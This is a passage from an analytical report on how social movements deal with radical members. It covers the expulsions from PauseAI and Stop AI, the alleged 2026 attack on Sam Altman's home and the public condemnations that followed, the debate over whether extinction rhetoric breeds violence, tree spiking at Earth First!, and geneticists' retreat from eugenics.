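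Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, stayed in the group and stood trial for the blockade. The San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She went to jail on 14 August 2026. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports a seven-day term, while ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report, puts it at 14 days. Both describe her as the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had been in jail the previous December, accused of breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI, so "first" presumably means the first to serve a sentence.

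### Whether expulsion breeds harder groups

Watson, Kirchner and Reichstadter all lost their places in a moderate group and founded a more radical one. LaSota's group became more dangerous after rationalists shut her out. These cases don't establish that expulsion makes people more extreme, but it may do so by taking them away from colleagues who might have restrained them.

But these cases are well known because of what happened afterwards. Suppose movements expel 100 radicals and keep 100 who are just as radical, and five people from each hundred go on to found a harder group. Expulsion then makes no difference to how many people found such groups. A writer who looks only at famous expulsions will still find five stories, and will probably never hear about the other 95 expelled people, who may have given up activism or joined something else. Harder groups also form without any expulsion.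 Dave Foreman, who helped found Earth First!, had left the Wilderness Society by choice.

The order of events also suggests that expulsion was not the main cause. Watson already believed in using force against property when he was expelled, and Stop AI's founders lost their places in PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. By Hall's account, Kirchner had hit him and given up on nonviolence before the group excluded him. Exclusion may have made Kirchner more desperate, but it cannot explain the alleged assault. Cryonicists had been freezing people since the 1960s, and the bylaw made them more combative in debates but not violent.

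Expulsion more clearly removed a restraint on the people expelled. Watson no longer needed Greenpeace's approval to sink ships, and Stop AI's founders could block doors without asking Elmore. Had they stayed, they might have done less, or done the same things in the parent group's name.

Groups that form after an expulsion also set limits. Stop AI accepted trespassing but excluded Kirchner over violence, and Sea Shepherd's American branch eventually gave up the tactics Watson had founded it to use. The most radical activists can leave or be forced out again, as Watson was, so the fact that a group began with an expulsion doesn't reliably predict how radical it will be decades later.

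A better test would use the records of many organisations to compare every expelled member with equally radical members who stayed. Even that comparison would be biased if boards expel the people they expect to cause the most trouble. Researchers could reduce the bias by studying only close votes, which would exclude Watson's 11-to-1 defeat, because members who narrowly survive a vote are probably similar to those who narrowly lose.

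### What a group protects and what it gives up

PauseAI's rule against breaking the law would mean little if organisers who openly planned to do so could keep their posts. Those organisers had to leave, so PauseAI had no part in the blockade for which a jury convicted Kaufmyn. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer quoted in Transformer, still fears that building a popular movement will link serious AI safety organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Expulsion cannot entirely prevent this, because protesters outside an organisation can still embarrass it.

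Expulsion can also limit legal and financial risk, though the expelled person may sue. The cost or availability of directors' insurance was part of the debate at both Sea Shepherd and the Society for Cryobiology. Insurers care about arrest warrants and lawsuits, and perhaps little about whether a founder's ideas are sound. RNZ reports that Sea Shepherd also keeps its national branches as separate legal entities to manage such risks.

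The case for expulsion is strongest when a member endangers others in the group. If Hall's account is right, Stop AI could not fairly have asked him to keep working with Kirchner, and it had good reason to keep Kirchner away from its money. The case is much weaker when the only danger is embarrassment. The cryobiologists refused to publish work that had nothing to do with freezing the dead, though publishing it would have endangered nobody.

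A group that expels someone also gives up much of its influence over that person. In 1968, Rowe could advise cryonicists on how to freeze a patient because they were still on speaking terms. After the split, cryobiologists told cryonicists to stop freezing people, and the cryonicists ignored them. Greenpeace says it would work with Sea Shepherd if doing so did not help endanger human life, but Watson had no need to accept that condition.

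Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders after Kirchner's departure, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Her argument supports keeping angry people in a disciplined group as long as they accept its rules, but it does not apply to someone who has already rejected them.

A group that expels a member also loses information about them. Stop AI could warn OpenAI about Kirchner because Stop AI's members had worked with him until a few days earlier and knew his court date and where he lived. PauseAI, which he had left more than a year before, was less likely to notice a change in him. Brennan's advice to stay in touch with friends in troubled groups suggests a compromise, in which an organisation takes away someone's post and access to money while one or two friends keep talking to them. Kirchner's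 friends were still looking for him nearly two weeks after he vanished, but he had left his phone behind.

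## Condemning violence in public: the attack on Sam Altman's home

PauseAI could remove Kirchner and Reichstadter because they worked with it as organisers. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, had only used its public Discord server, so PauseAI had no role to remove him from. It banned his account and condemned the attack.

### The attack and the court case

At about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire. Less than an hour later, Moreno-Gama was hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair, according to the criminal complaint that Lozano and Oyekanmi describe. Security staff told investigators that he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police arrested him and found a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

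Authorities say he wrote in the document about "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. He allegedly added that "if I am going to advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example. If he wrote this, he wanted others to copy him. Prosecutors say he also carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

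Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes firebombs. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, added state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, calling the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life" (Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026)). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026).

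His public defender, Diamond Ward, says that prosecutors have inflated "a vandalism case" to please a billionaire and score political points. She told reporters that he has autism and a history of mental illness, and that he had been working at a pizzeria and attending community college in Texas (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*).

Police have also considered whether he had help. According to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), a young woman phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. He spent that night in Redding, in northern California, and the authorities have not explained why. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a hotel room registered to him.

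On 8 July, the latest court date reported, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial, but Ward said the defence was not seeking it for now.

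### What PauseAI said

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) begins by condemning the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". PauseAI unconditionally wished Altman and his family safety. Its explanation of why people fear AI comes several paragraphs later, so few readers could mistake it for an excuse.

PauseAI then described its contact with the suspect, because some commentators had called him a "PauseAI activist". He had posted 34 messages on its server in about two years, but had attended no events, joined no campaigns and held no role. This description probably helped PauseAI more than the condemnation did, because any group can say it opposes violence, but reporters could check the server and embarrass PauseAI if it had lied.

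None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI offered the warning as proof that it takes moderation seriously, though a critic could answer that somebody noticed a sign of trouble and took it no further. Still, moderators had little to go on. In a December 2025 message quoted by Goldman, he used language much like what people write when they want others to sign a petition: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

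PauseAI banned him after news of the attack. He was already in custody by then, so the ban protected nobody and only marked him as an outsider. Discord also banned him, for "off-platform behavior".

After the ban, a moderator began deleting his messages, which PauseAI says is its normal practice with banned users, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI disclosed this itself. If a reporter had found the deletion first, it would have looked like a cover-up. Scientists who report their own errors seem to lose fewer citations than those whose errors are exposed by others, and an advocacy group may benefit from candour in the same way. Other groups could avoid the problem by saving an account's records before banning it.

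PauseAI also argued that peaceful movements prevent violence. Without them, it said, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Mauro Lubrano, the extremism researcher, gave Goldman a historical example that lends this some support. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, had objected to how employers introduced the machines and turned to violence after nobody listened. For this reason, he advises engaging with groups that oppose AI.

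Moreno-Gama's case counts against this argument. He had found two organisations that offered peaceful things to do, PauseAI and Stop AI, but apparently did none of them. One failure does not refute a claim about averages, and nobody can count the people who joined a march instead of turning violent. But a movement that gives frightened people something to do also frightens more people. If a campaign doubles the number of people who expect extinction, it reduces attacks only if it also cuts the share who turn violent by more than half. PauseAI gave no evidence on either number.

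PauseAI accused "a handful of commentators" of using the attack to paint the whole AI safety movement as extremist, which it called "as opportunistic as it is wrong". Some of those commentators did have something to gain, but that doesn't make their accusation false. PauseAI also used its statement to argue for its own cause, writing that leading experts share its concerns and that most people want a pause. Neither claim is relevant to whether PauseAI bore any blame. It also called the suspect "a lone individual", but two months later police were still investigating whether the suspect had acted alone.

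### Two shorter statements

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, responded on the day of the attack. In a statement that Lozano and Oyekanmi quote, its president, Anthony Aguirre, called "violence and intimidation of any kind" unacceptable in debates about AI. He did not discuss the suspect, and so avoided making factual errors. But the institute has its own ties to PauseAI. Its open letter of March 2023 inspired the group's name, and it is now the group's largest single funder. Aguirre's sentence did not explain what the institute's money had paid for.

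Stop AI responded on 14 April. It said that the suspect had asked whether speaking of violence would get him banned, and that the group had removed both its founders the year before. It also said that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier accusation that Sam Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member. Its statement that its "current leadership" was committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements" was more careful, because it made no promise about the people who had left. Valerie Sizemore told Goldman that some members were anxious about becoming too closely associated with the attack.

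### The case against talk of extinction

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, went furthest in blaming the movement's ideas. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes him as calling the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But the attack does not follow from the book's title unless a reader also believes that violence would slow AI down, that nothing lawful could, and that it is right to kill for this purpose. A fire at one executive's gate would not stop OpenAI, let alone its competitors.

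Nirit Weiss-Blatt's claim is easier to defend. After reading the suspect's Discord posts, she concluded that he had gone through a long radicalisation "shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric". That can be true even if the argument for violence is unsound, as long as a few frightened people draw that conclusion themselves. She also pointed Goldman to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Holly Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time humanity may have. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence there, but says that Elmore is "raising the stakes about doom".

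Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, said that some of the conversation about AI was not responsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". He described "doomers" as having a very dark view of humanity. His remarks were more balanced than the shortest quotations suggest. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he also mocked people who promise that everyone will soon live by the beach and paint watercolours, and said that AI companies must explain the benefits of their work much better.

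Some evidence supports the accusers. If the document is genuine, fear of extinction helps to explain why Moreno-Gama chose Altman and OpenAI. He also spent time on forums where people discussed that fear, and his question to Stop AI suggests that he was thinking about violence months before the attack. It is uncertain whether he would have hurt or threatened someone else if he had never heard of AI risk. If Ward is right about his psychosis, the warnings may have influenced his choice of target more than his turn to violence.

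His wording shows how hard it is to trace an influence. "Close to midnight" resembles the title of the documentary that Weiss-Blatt criticised, but he could have picked up the phrase almost anywhere, because people have used midnight as a symbol of catastrophe since atomic scientists introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947.

Violence over AI also has motives other than fear of extinction. Shortly before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". Banning books about extinction would not address that grievance.

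### Replies to the accusers

Lubrano distinguishes violent opponents of technology from people who want a pause. By that distinction, PauseAI doesn't share the attacker's methods, but this doesn't fully answer Weiss-Blatt, who blames the group for the fear it spreads.

Another reply is that AI executives have used the same language. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* collects examples. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Casey Newton, who wrote the column, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the quotations are public.

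This reply is awkward for Lehane, who works for Altman, but it does not show that such talk is harmless. If warnings of extinction radicalise people, the executives deserve some of the blame too. However, executives mostly say that AI could be catastrophic and that their own company will build it carefully, which leaves a frightened reader some hope, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die whoever builds it. If hopelessness drives people to violence, their version may be more dangerous, but nobody has tested this.

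Altman himself first suspected the influence of a recent New Yorker investigation of him. In a blog post after the attack, he called the investigation "incendiary" and reflected on the power of words. He also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Journalists were therefore blamed for the firebomb as well as AI safety advocates, although the journalists had written about Altman's honesty, not about extinction.

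Wright separates questions that the accusers conflated. He thinks that speakers are not morally responsible for crimes they neither wanted nor encouraged, and that holding them legally responsible would endanger liberal democracy. But he thinks it is still reasonable to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, because a conscientious speaker could then find a safer way to make the same point.

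Wright then suggests a rival cause, that some people turn desperate because they see the rich blocking every lawful remedy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and candidates who support it. Wright sees no reason to give this explanation less weight than Yudkowsky's arguments. He has no more evidence about Moreno-Gama's thinking than Krishnan does, but the two explanations are compatible. A person who expects extinction and has given up on politics has more reason to consider violence than someone to whom only one of these applies. PauseAI's claim about peaceful outlets rests on the same idea.

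### What would show that rhetoric causes violence

A trial could provide part of the answer. Investigators may be able to establish from phones, messages and medical records what Moreno-Gama read, when he first considered violence and when he became ill. Weiss-Blatt's account would look much weaker if he had planned to hurt someone before he encountered AI risk, and stronger if he had been well and peaceful until then. Even so, one case cannot show what he would have done without the reading.

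Researchers could instead check whether attacks rise after a bestselling book or a famous open letter, but attacks are still too rare for this to work. If attacks averaged one a year and were independent of each other, chance alone would produce two or more in about 26% of years, so two attacks in the year after a book came out would show very little. Four or more would happen by chance in only about 2% of years. But attackers imitate one another, and AI companies become more powerful and less popular from year to year, so even four attacks might have another cause.

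An experiment could avoid these problems by measuring attitudes. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, that it poses a serious but manageable risk, or something unrelated, and then ask whether violence against AI companies is ever justified. Half of each group could also read about a lawful campaign they might join. If reading about the campaign reduced approval of violence, that would lend some support to PauseAI's claim. Approving of violence in a survey is very different from committing it, and the few people who might commit it may react differently from everyone else. But if reading that AI will almost certainly kill everyone did not change even approval of violence, the accusers would have a weaker case.

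Comparing attackers with peaceful readers would also help. Many people have read warnings of extinction and nearly all have never attacked anyone, so the warnings are clearly not enough by themselves to cause violence. Researchers would need to find out what else the attackers had in common, such as isolation or untreated illness.

Even proof of a small effect would not settle whether people should stop giving the warnings. If AI could cause extinction, keeping quiet could lead to far more deaths than a rare attack would. The evidence would matter more for how advocates speak, for example whether they tell frightened readers what they can lawfully do.

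### An experiment on distancing

After the attack, PauseAI had to decide how to respond in public. Simpson and colleagues had guessed that moderates would gain more from radicals by publicly dissociating themselves from them. *They're going too far* tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults. Preregistration means that researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data, so they can't choose the analysis that gives the best result.

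Participants read about two invented climate groups. The first used either moderate tactics, such as marches, or radical ones, such as vandalism. The second was always moderate, and either endorsed what the first had done or distanced itself from it. Participants then rated the second group, with these average scores for support:

| Tactics of the first group | Moderates endorsed them | Moderates distanced themselves |
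|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3.84 | 3.72 |
| Radical | 3.96 | 4.60 |

When the moderates distanced themselves from the other group, reading about radicals raised participants' support for the moderates by 0.88 of a point (*d* = 0.48), more than three times the effect Simpson and colleagues found. A person who had read about radicals would support the moderates more than a person who had not about 63% of the time. When the moderates endorsed the other group, reading about radicals made no significant difference (*d* = 0.07). Participants' willingness to act on the moderates' behalf followed the same pattern. Participants thought moderates who rejected the radicals were less radical, and so identified with those moderates more.

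PauseAI could take some encouragement from this, but the experiment did not test what happens when moderates stay silent. It shows only that rejecting radicals is better than endorsing them, which no serious AI safety group was considering. The moderates in the American experiments said nothing about the radicals and gained a little (*d* = 0.14), which suggests that the effect of silence falls somewhere between those of rejection and endorsement. That comparison is rough, because the studies were done in different countries with different participants.

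Distancing also made moderates seem less warm when the other group had done nothing radical. Participants rated their warmth at 4.05, compared with 4.43 when they endorsed the group. An AI researcher probably risks little by publicly rejecting a firebomber, but one who also rejects PauseAI, a peaceful group, may seem disloyal and gain nothing.

The Austrian participants were reacting to vandalism by an organised group, while PauseAI had to respond to the alleged attempted murder of a named man by a stranger. The sample also included only 96 women over 65, short of the 176 the researchers had wanted. More importantly, every participant read the moderates' position, but most people who hear of a real attack never read the statements that follow it.

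### Giving up tree spiking

PauseAI had never allowed violence, so it did not have to give up any tactic to condemn it. By contrast, Judi Bari and other Earth First! activists in northern California renounced a tactic their own movement had promoted when they rejected tree spiking in April 1990. Spikes driven into trees could wreck saws, and spikers usually warned the timber company, hoping that it would leave the trees standing.

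In May 1987 a band saw at a Louisiana-Pacific mill in Cloverdale, California, hit a spike and broke apart. Part of the blade struck George Alexander, a 23-year-old mill worker, breaking his jaw and knocking out several teeth. The company and much of the press blamed Earth First!, but prosecutors never charged anyone. Bari later wrote that the main suspect was a landowner with no connection to the movement, and that Alexander had complained that the saw blades were in poor condition.

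Bari, a carpenter and former union organiser, wanted timber workers as allies against companies that she thought were destroying both the forests and the workers' jobs. At a conference in early 1990, Gene Lawhorn, an Oregon mill worker, challenged her to renounce tree spiking if she wanted workers' trust. She and her colleagues were also planning Redwood Summer, a season of mass protests modelled on the civil rights movement's 1964 campaign in Mississippi. The protests would bring many strangers to the forests, and a clear rule would make it easier to keep them peaceful.

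The renunciation helped Bari talk to workers, but it divided her movement. Dave Foreman had published instructions for spiking trees, and activists in other regions did not feel bound by a decision made in California. Foreman left Earth First! later that year, unhappy with its turn towards left-wing politics.

Earth First!'s promise to stop one kind of sabotage also failed to protect Bari from suspicion. On 24 May 1990, about six weeks later, a bomb exploded under the driver's seat of her car in Oakland and badly injured her. Police arrested her and her passenger, Darryl Cherney, on the theory that they were carrying the bomb. Prosecutors never charged them, and in 2002 a federal jury awarded Cherney and Bari's estate $4.4 million over the way FBI agents and Oakland police had treated them. Officers who already saw Earth First! as a group of saboteurs apparently gave little weight to its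 promise.

Still, mill workers had more reason to believe Bari than if she had only called Alexander's injury regrettable, because she had given up tree spiking and angered friends by doing so. AI safety groups would find it hard to do the same. Earth First! could stop spiking trees without changing its beliefs about forests, but Krishnan and Weiss-Blatt object to the claim that AI may kill everyone, and that claim is the reason the movement exists. Advocates could more easily give up particular ways of speaking, such as Kirchner's description of AI developers as guilty of attempted murder.

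### Whether condemning concedes a link

Some advocates may prefer to say nothing, because people do not usually issue statements about crimes unconnected to them, and a condemnation can suggest that the speaker bears some responsibility. PauseAI's statement had a section on the "Suspect's connection to PauseAI", and some readers would have learned of the connection from it. Condemning one attack also leads people to expect the group to condemn the next, and critics can then treat a late reply as approval.

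Answering reporters also takes time. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the attack. She told Goldman that she had to switch between work she was proud of and being "smeared".

The objection is weak once the link is public. Commentators had already described Moreno-Gama as a PauseAI activist, so if PauseAI had stayed silent, they would have been left to explain his 34 messages. The objection is stronger for a university researcher who has never had contact with him. Volunteering a statement may create an association that nobody had made, though briefly answering a reporter's question is unlikely to.

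Aguirre condemned the attack without discussing any relationship between his group and the suspect, which was probably enough on the first day, when few facts were known. PauseAI needed to explain its relationship to the suspect because people were making false claims about it, and Stop AI needed to do the same because of its own history with Kirchner.

Nobody has measured how often people learn of a group's link to an attack only from the group's condemnation. Researchers could show people a news report of the attack that does not mention PauseAI, then give a random half of them PauseAI's statement. If those who read the statement trusted PauseAI less than the others did, the result would support the advocates who prefer silence. The researchers should repeat the test with a report that calls the suspect a PauseAI activist, since PauseAI faced that situation.

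## How geneticists withdrew from eugenics

From about 1915, many American geneticists left eugenics without announcing it, which avoided drawing attention to their own part in the movement. Most of them kept their doubts out of the popular press for the next ten years, while eugenicists used the authority of genetics to campaign for new laws.

### Geneticists inside the movement

Early geneticists joined the eugenics movement partly because their science seemed to show that eugenics would work. Breeders could use Mendel's laws to predict the offspring of a cross, and until about 1910 many geneticists believed that a single gene determined each trait. Ludmerer, in *Genetics and American Society* (1972), estimated that perhaps half of American geneticists took part in the movement at some time. Of the 100 members of the general committee of the 1928 International Congress of Genetics, 42 had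 been active in it. Every member of the first editorial board of *Genetics*, a leading journal founded in 1916, had joined or supported the movement, including Thomas Hunt Morgan, who later won a Nobel prize, Raymond Pearl and Herbert Jennings.

Charles Davenport built much of the movement's organisation. He was secretary of the eugenics committee of the American Breeders' Association, and he persuaded a wealthy widow, Mrs E. H. Harriman, to pay for the Eugenics Record Office. In 1918 she gave the office and a $500,000 endowment to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research foundation (DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)*).

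The office trained more than 200 field workers to collect family histories, and much of what they collected was gossip. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) quotes a worker's notes on William Dack, who had died almost 50 years earlier. Old neighbours remembered him as "a peculiar, silly old fellow who drank a good deal". The office turned such memories into family trees and looked for Mendelian patterns in them. In 1919 Davenport attributed a love of the sea in naval officers' families to a recessive gene.

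Harry Laughlin, the office's superintendent, drafted a model law for compulsory sterilisation, which several American states and Nazi Germany drew on. He also told Congress that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were biologically inferior, and in 1924 Congress passed an act that severely restricted their entry.

The statistician Karl Pearson directed a eugenics laboratory in London and founded the journal *Annals of Eugenics*. R. A. Fisher, who helped reconcile Mendel's laws with the statistics of traits such as height, edited the journal after him. Fisher believed in eugenics but thought the members of the Eugenics Education Society stupid, and he spent a grant from them on his own research.

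In 1913 David Heron, a colleague of Pearson's and one of the harshest early critics of the American work, accused Davenport and others of carelessness and of collecting data to suit a theory. Heron was a eugenicist too, and his attack was boundary work, meant to protect eugenics from research that he feared would put it "entirely outside the pale of true science".

### Leaving quietly

Morgan's interest in eugenics was brief. In May 1910 he asked Davenport to write to him about it, or better, to come and talk to his colleagues over lunch (Morgan (1910), in *T.H. Morgan letter to Charles Davenport requesting eugenics information*). He later became a director of the Eugenics Record Office but did little for it.

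In January 1915 Morgan told Davenport in a private letter that he was resigning. Ludmerer writes that Morgan left the breeders' association, by then the American Genetic Association, whereas Allen writes that he left its committee on animal breeding. Morgan objected to "reckless statements" in the association's *Journal of Heredity* and thought that some geneticists should "set a better standard". Davenport replied that the journal sometimes made him ashamed too, but he remained a eugenicist until he died in 1944.

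Other geneticists lost interest because heredity was turning out to be more complicated than they had thought. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen had shown that genetically identical beans could differ considerably because of their environment. Edward East and Rollins Emerson found that many genes together determined some plant traits. But East and many others doubted only that eugenics could work yet, and in 1924 he still called it "a cause fundamentally good."

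Geneticists also began to keep genetics and eugenics apart. In 1920 several insisted on holding their next international congress separately from the eugenicists'. But Jennings, Fisher and other prominent geneticists presented research at the eugenics congress in New York the following year. An outsider reading the programme would have concluded that they approved of eugenics.

Geneticists' silence mattered most in the debate over immigration. Laughlin compared each nationality's share of prisoners with its share of the population, and concluded that southern and eastern Europeans were more inclined to crime. Joseph Gilman, a professor of business administration, pointed out in 1924 that Laughlin had compared prison figures from 1921 with the 1910 census. Many immigrants had arrived in between, which made their crime rate look too high. Laughlin had also ignored that a larger share of immigrants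 were young men, the group most likely to be in prison anywhere.

Finding these mistakes required no genetics, but according to Ludmerer virtually no prominent geneticist publicly contradicted Laughlin in the early 1920s. Jennings was an exception. He published a reanalysis of Laughlin's data in a magazine in December 1923, and the House immigration committee reluctantly invited him to testify the next month. It put him in an afternoon session with five other speakers, gave him a few minutes and asked him to send a written report. The bill passed both houses by large majorities.

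### Public attacks and the end of the record office

More geneticists spoke out after the act passed. Pearl had once wanted to spread eugenic ideals "like a new religion", but in 1927 he attacked the movement in *The American Mercury*, a magazine for general readers. He called its literature "a mingled mess of ill-grounded and uncritical sociology, economics, anthropology, and politics". He also argued that eugenicists contradicted well-established genetics when they taught that superior people have superior children. Pearl worried most about guilt by association, because eugenicists presented their propaganda as the considered view of geneticists and the public believed them.

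H. J. Muller, a former student of Morgan's and another future Nobel laureate, spoke at the eugenicists' own international congress in 1932 and attacked what he called "the naïve doctrine" that the economically dominant classes and races are genetically superior. The American Society of Human Genetics' *Facing Our History* (2023) quotes the speech.

The following year the Nazi government introduced compulsory sterilisation and dismissed thousands of scholars for racial or political reasons. Many American eugenicists praised the sterilisation law. L. C. Dunn, a geneticist at Columbia University, visited Germany and saw what could happen when a government turned unproven theories into law. He reported this in 1935 to John Merriam, president of the Carnegie Institution, which still funded the record office.

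In 1923 Merriam had asked Morgan, Pearl and others about the work of the office's parent department at Cold Spring Harbor, and they had told him it was mostly second- or third-rate. In 1930 a visiting committee objected to how heavily Davenport and Laughlin relied on field workers' subjective judgements. A second review, which Allen dates to both 1935 and 1937, found that researchers had hardly used the records and that the office was spending its money on "a futile system for indexing".

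The institution renamed the office the Genetics Record Office on 1 July 1939 and closed it six months later (DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*). Allen thinks scientific criticism may have had its greatest effect on funders like the institution, although Davenport's retirement and Laughlin's poor health also contributed. Only the institution could close the office, and private advice could reach it, but it took 16 years to act on that advice.

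In the summer of 1939 some of the geneticists at an international congress in Edinburgh circulated an informal resolution that became known as the Geneticists' Manifesto. Ludmerer describes it as a condemnation of eugenics, racism and Nazi doctrines. But the text, which *Nature* printed that September, still included the hope that people would choose to improve human heredity once society had become more equal. The congress never adopted it. The Genetics Society of America discussed a formal condemnation of eugenics or Nazi race doctrines during the 1930s, but its members would not agree to one. The Society for Cryobiology's members later voted overwhelmingly for their rule against cryonics, but few of them had ever practised cryonics.

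### Critics who still wanted eugenics

The historian Daniel Kevles distinguishes "mainline" eugenicists, who were mostly conservative and prejudiced about class and race, from "reform" eugenicists. The reformers were mostly liberal or left-wing, rejected those prejudices, and thought scientists knew too little about human heredity to justify compulsion. Kevles counts Jennings and the British biologists J. B. S. Haldane, Lancelot Hogben and Julian Huxley among the reformers.

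Muller wanted to encourage people with valuable qualities to have more children, whatever their class or race. According to Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics*, most geneticists still believed that "feebleminded" people should not reproduce, even after they knew that sterilisation would do little to make the condition rarer. "Feebleminded" was a loose label for people whom doctors or officials thought mentally deficient.

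Whether these geneticists left eugenics depends on what the word means. Diane Paul, in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, notes that older historians called Jennings and Haldane critics of eugenics because they used the word for the prejudiced movement of the 1920s. If eugenics includes any programme to improve human heredity through selective breeding, both men were supporters. People who accuse today's transhumanists of eugenics and those who reject the charge often disagree about the definition in the same way.

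The reformers had to set themselves apart by explaining which kinds of selection they opposed and why, and a newspaper reader could easily miss the difference. They had no rule as simple as PauseAI's ban on breaking the law.

### Why sterilisation barely reduces a rare recessive trait

The best-known scientific argument against eugenics starts from a rule that the English mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg derived independently in 1908. Everyone has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A recessive trait appears only in people with two copies of the version that causes it. People with only one such copy are *carriers*, who can pass it on without having the trait.

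Let *q* be the proportion of copies of the gene that are harmful. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a child has two harmful copies with probability *q*² and exactly one with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the trait. Then *q*² is 0.0001, so *q* is 0.01, and the proportion of carriers is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 in 100. A town of 10,000 people would have one affected person, with two harmful copies, and 198 carriers, with one each. Sterilising the affected person would therefore stop only 2 of the 200 harmful copies, or 1%, from being passed on, and geneticists at the time had no test to identify the carriers.

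If a government sterilises every affected person before they have children, *q* falls to *q* ÷ (1 + *q*) in the next generation. After *n* generations, it is *q* ÷ (1 + *nq*). The table applies the formula to this trait and to a much more common one, which initially affects 1 person in 100.

| Generations of sterilisation | Rare trait: affected per 10,000 | Rare trait: carriers per 10,000 | Common trait: affected per 10,000 |
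|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 198 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 196 | 83 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 189 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 180 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 132 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.8 |

Halving the number of people with the rare trait would take about 41 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. This estimate is optimistic because the formula leaves out new mutations, which add harmful copies in every generation, and assumes that affected people would otherwise have as many children as everyone else. If they already have fewer, sterilising them achieves even less.

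Davenport promised in 1912 that keeping "defectives" from breeding for one generation would reduce their number "to practically nothing". The British geneticist R. C. Punnett said much the same that year, but he corrected himself in 1917 after working out how slow selection would be.

The calculation discredited the promise of quick results, but Paul finds that it led no committed eugenicist to abandon eugenics. Fisher replied that feeblemindedness was not rare, and the last column of the table shows why this matters. On his assumptions, a few generations of sterilisation would achieve a good deal. He added that nobody had ever expected to eliminate the last case. Jennings did much to explain to the public why results would be slow, but still wrote that "every case saved is a gain". In the 1920s most people even took the rule as a reason to look for hidden carriers.

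Fisher's reply fails if no single recessive gene causes feeblemindedness, and by the 1930s Lionel Penrose, a British physician and geneticist, and others had shown that the condition had many causes. The category was also unreliable. During the First World War, the US Army gave 1.7 million recruits a test that made no allowance for differences in background, and 47% of the white recruits and 89% of the Black recruits counted as feebleminded by eugenicists' standards.

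No calculation, however accurate, could have settled whether governments may sterilise people against their will. Paul points out that by the 1970s people took the Hardy–Weinberg rule as obvious proof that eugenics was futile, though the mathematics hadn't changed. People had come to value individual rights much more.

### Whether silence protected genetics

Ludmerer portrays geneticists fairly favourably. In his account, they helped build the eugenics movement and later helped destroy it, and by speaking out they defended their science's standards of evidence against political misuse. Allen puts more weight on the years before 1925, when doubters such as Morgan confided in colleagues but said nothing publicly. He argues that the public therefore thought geneticists approved of eugenics.

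Sixteen American states had passed sterilisation laws by 1917, and 30 had by 1931. Ludmerer gives several reasons why geneticists objected so little. Some thought sterilisation might work in selected cases, eugenicists disagreed about it, and the subject never became a major public issue. Most importantly, he says, states generally did not enforce the laws.

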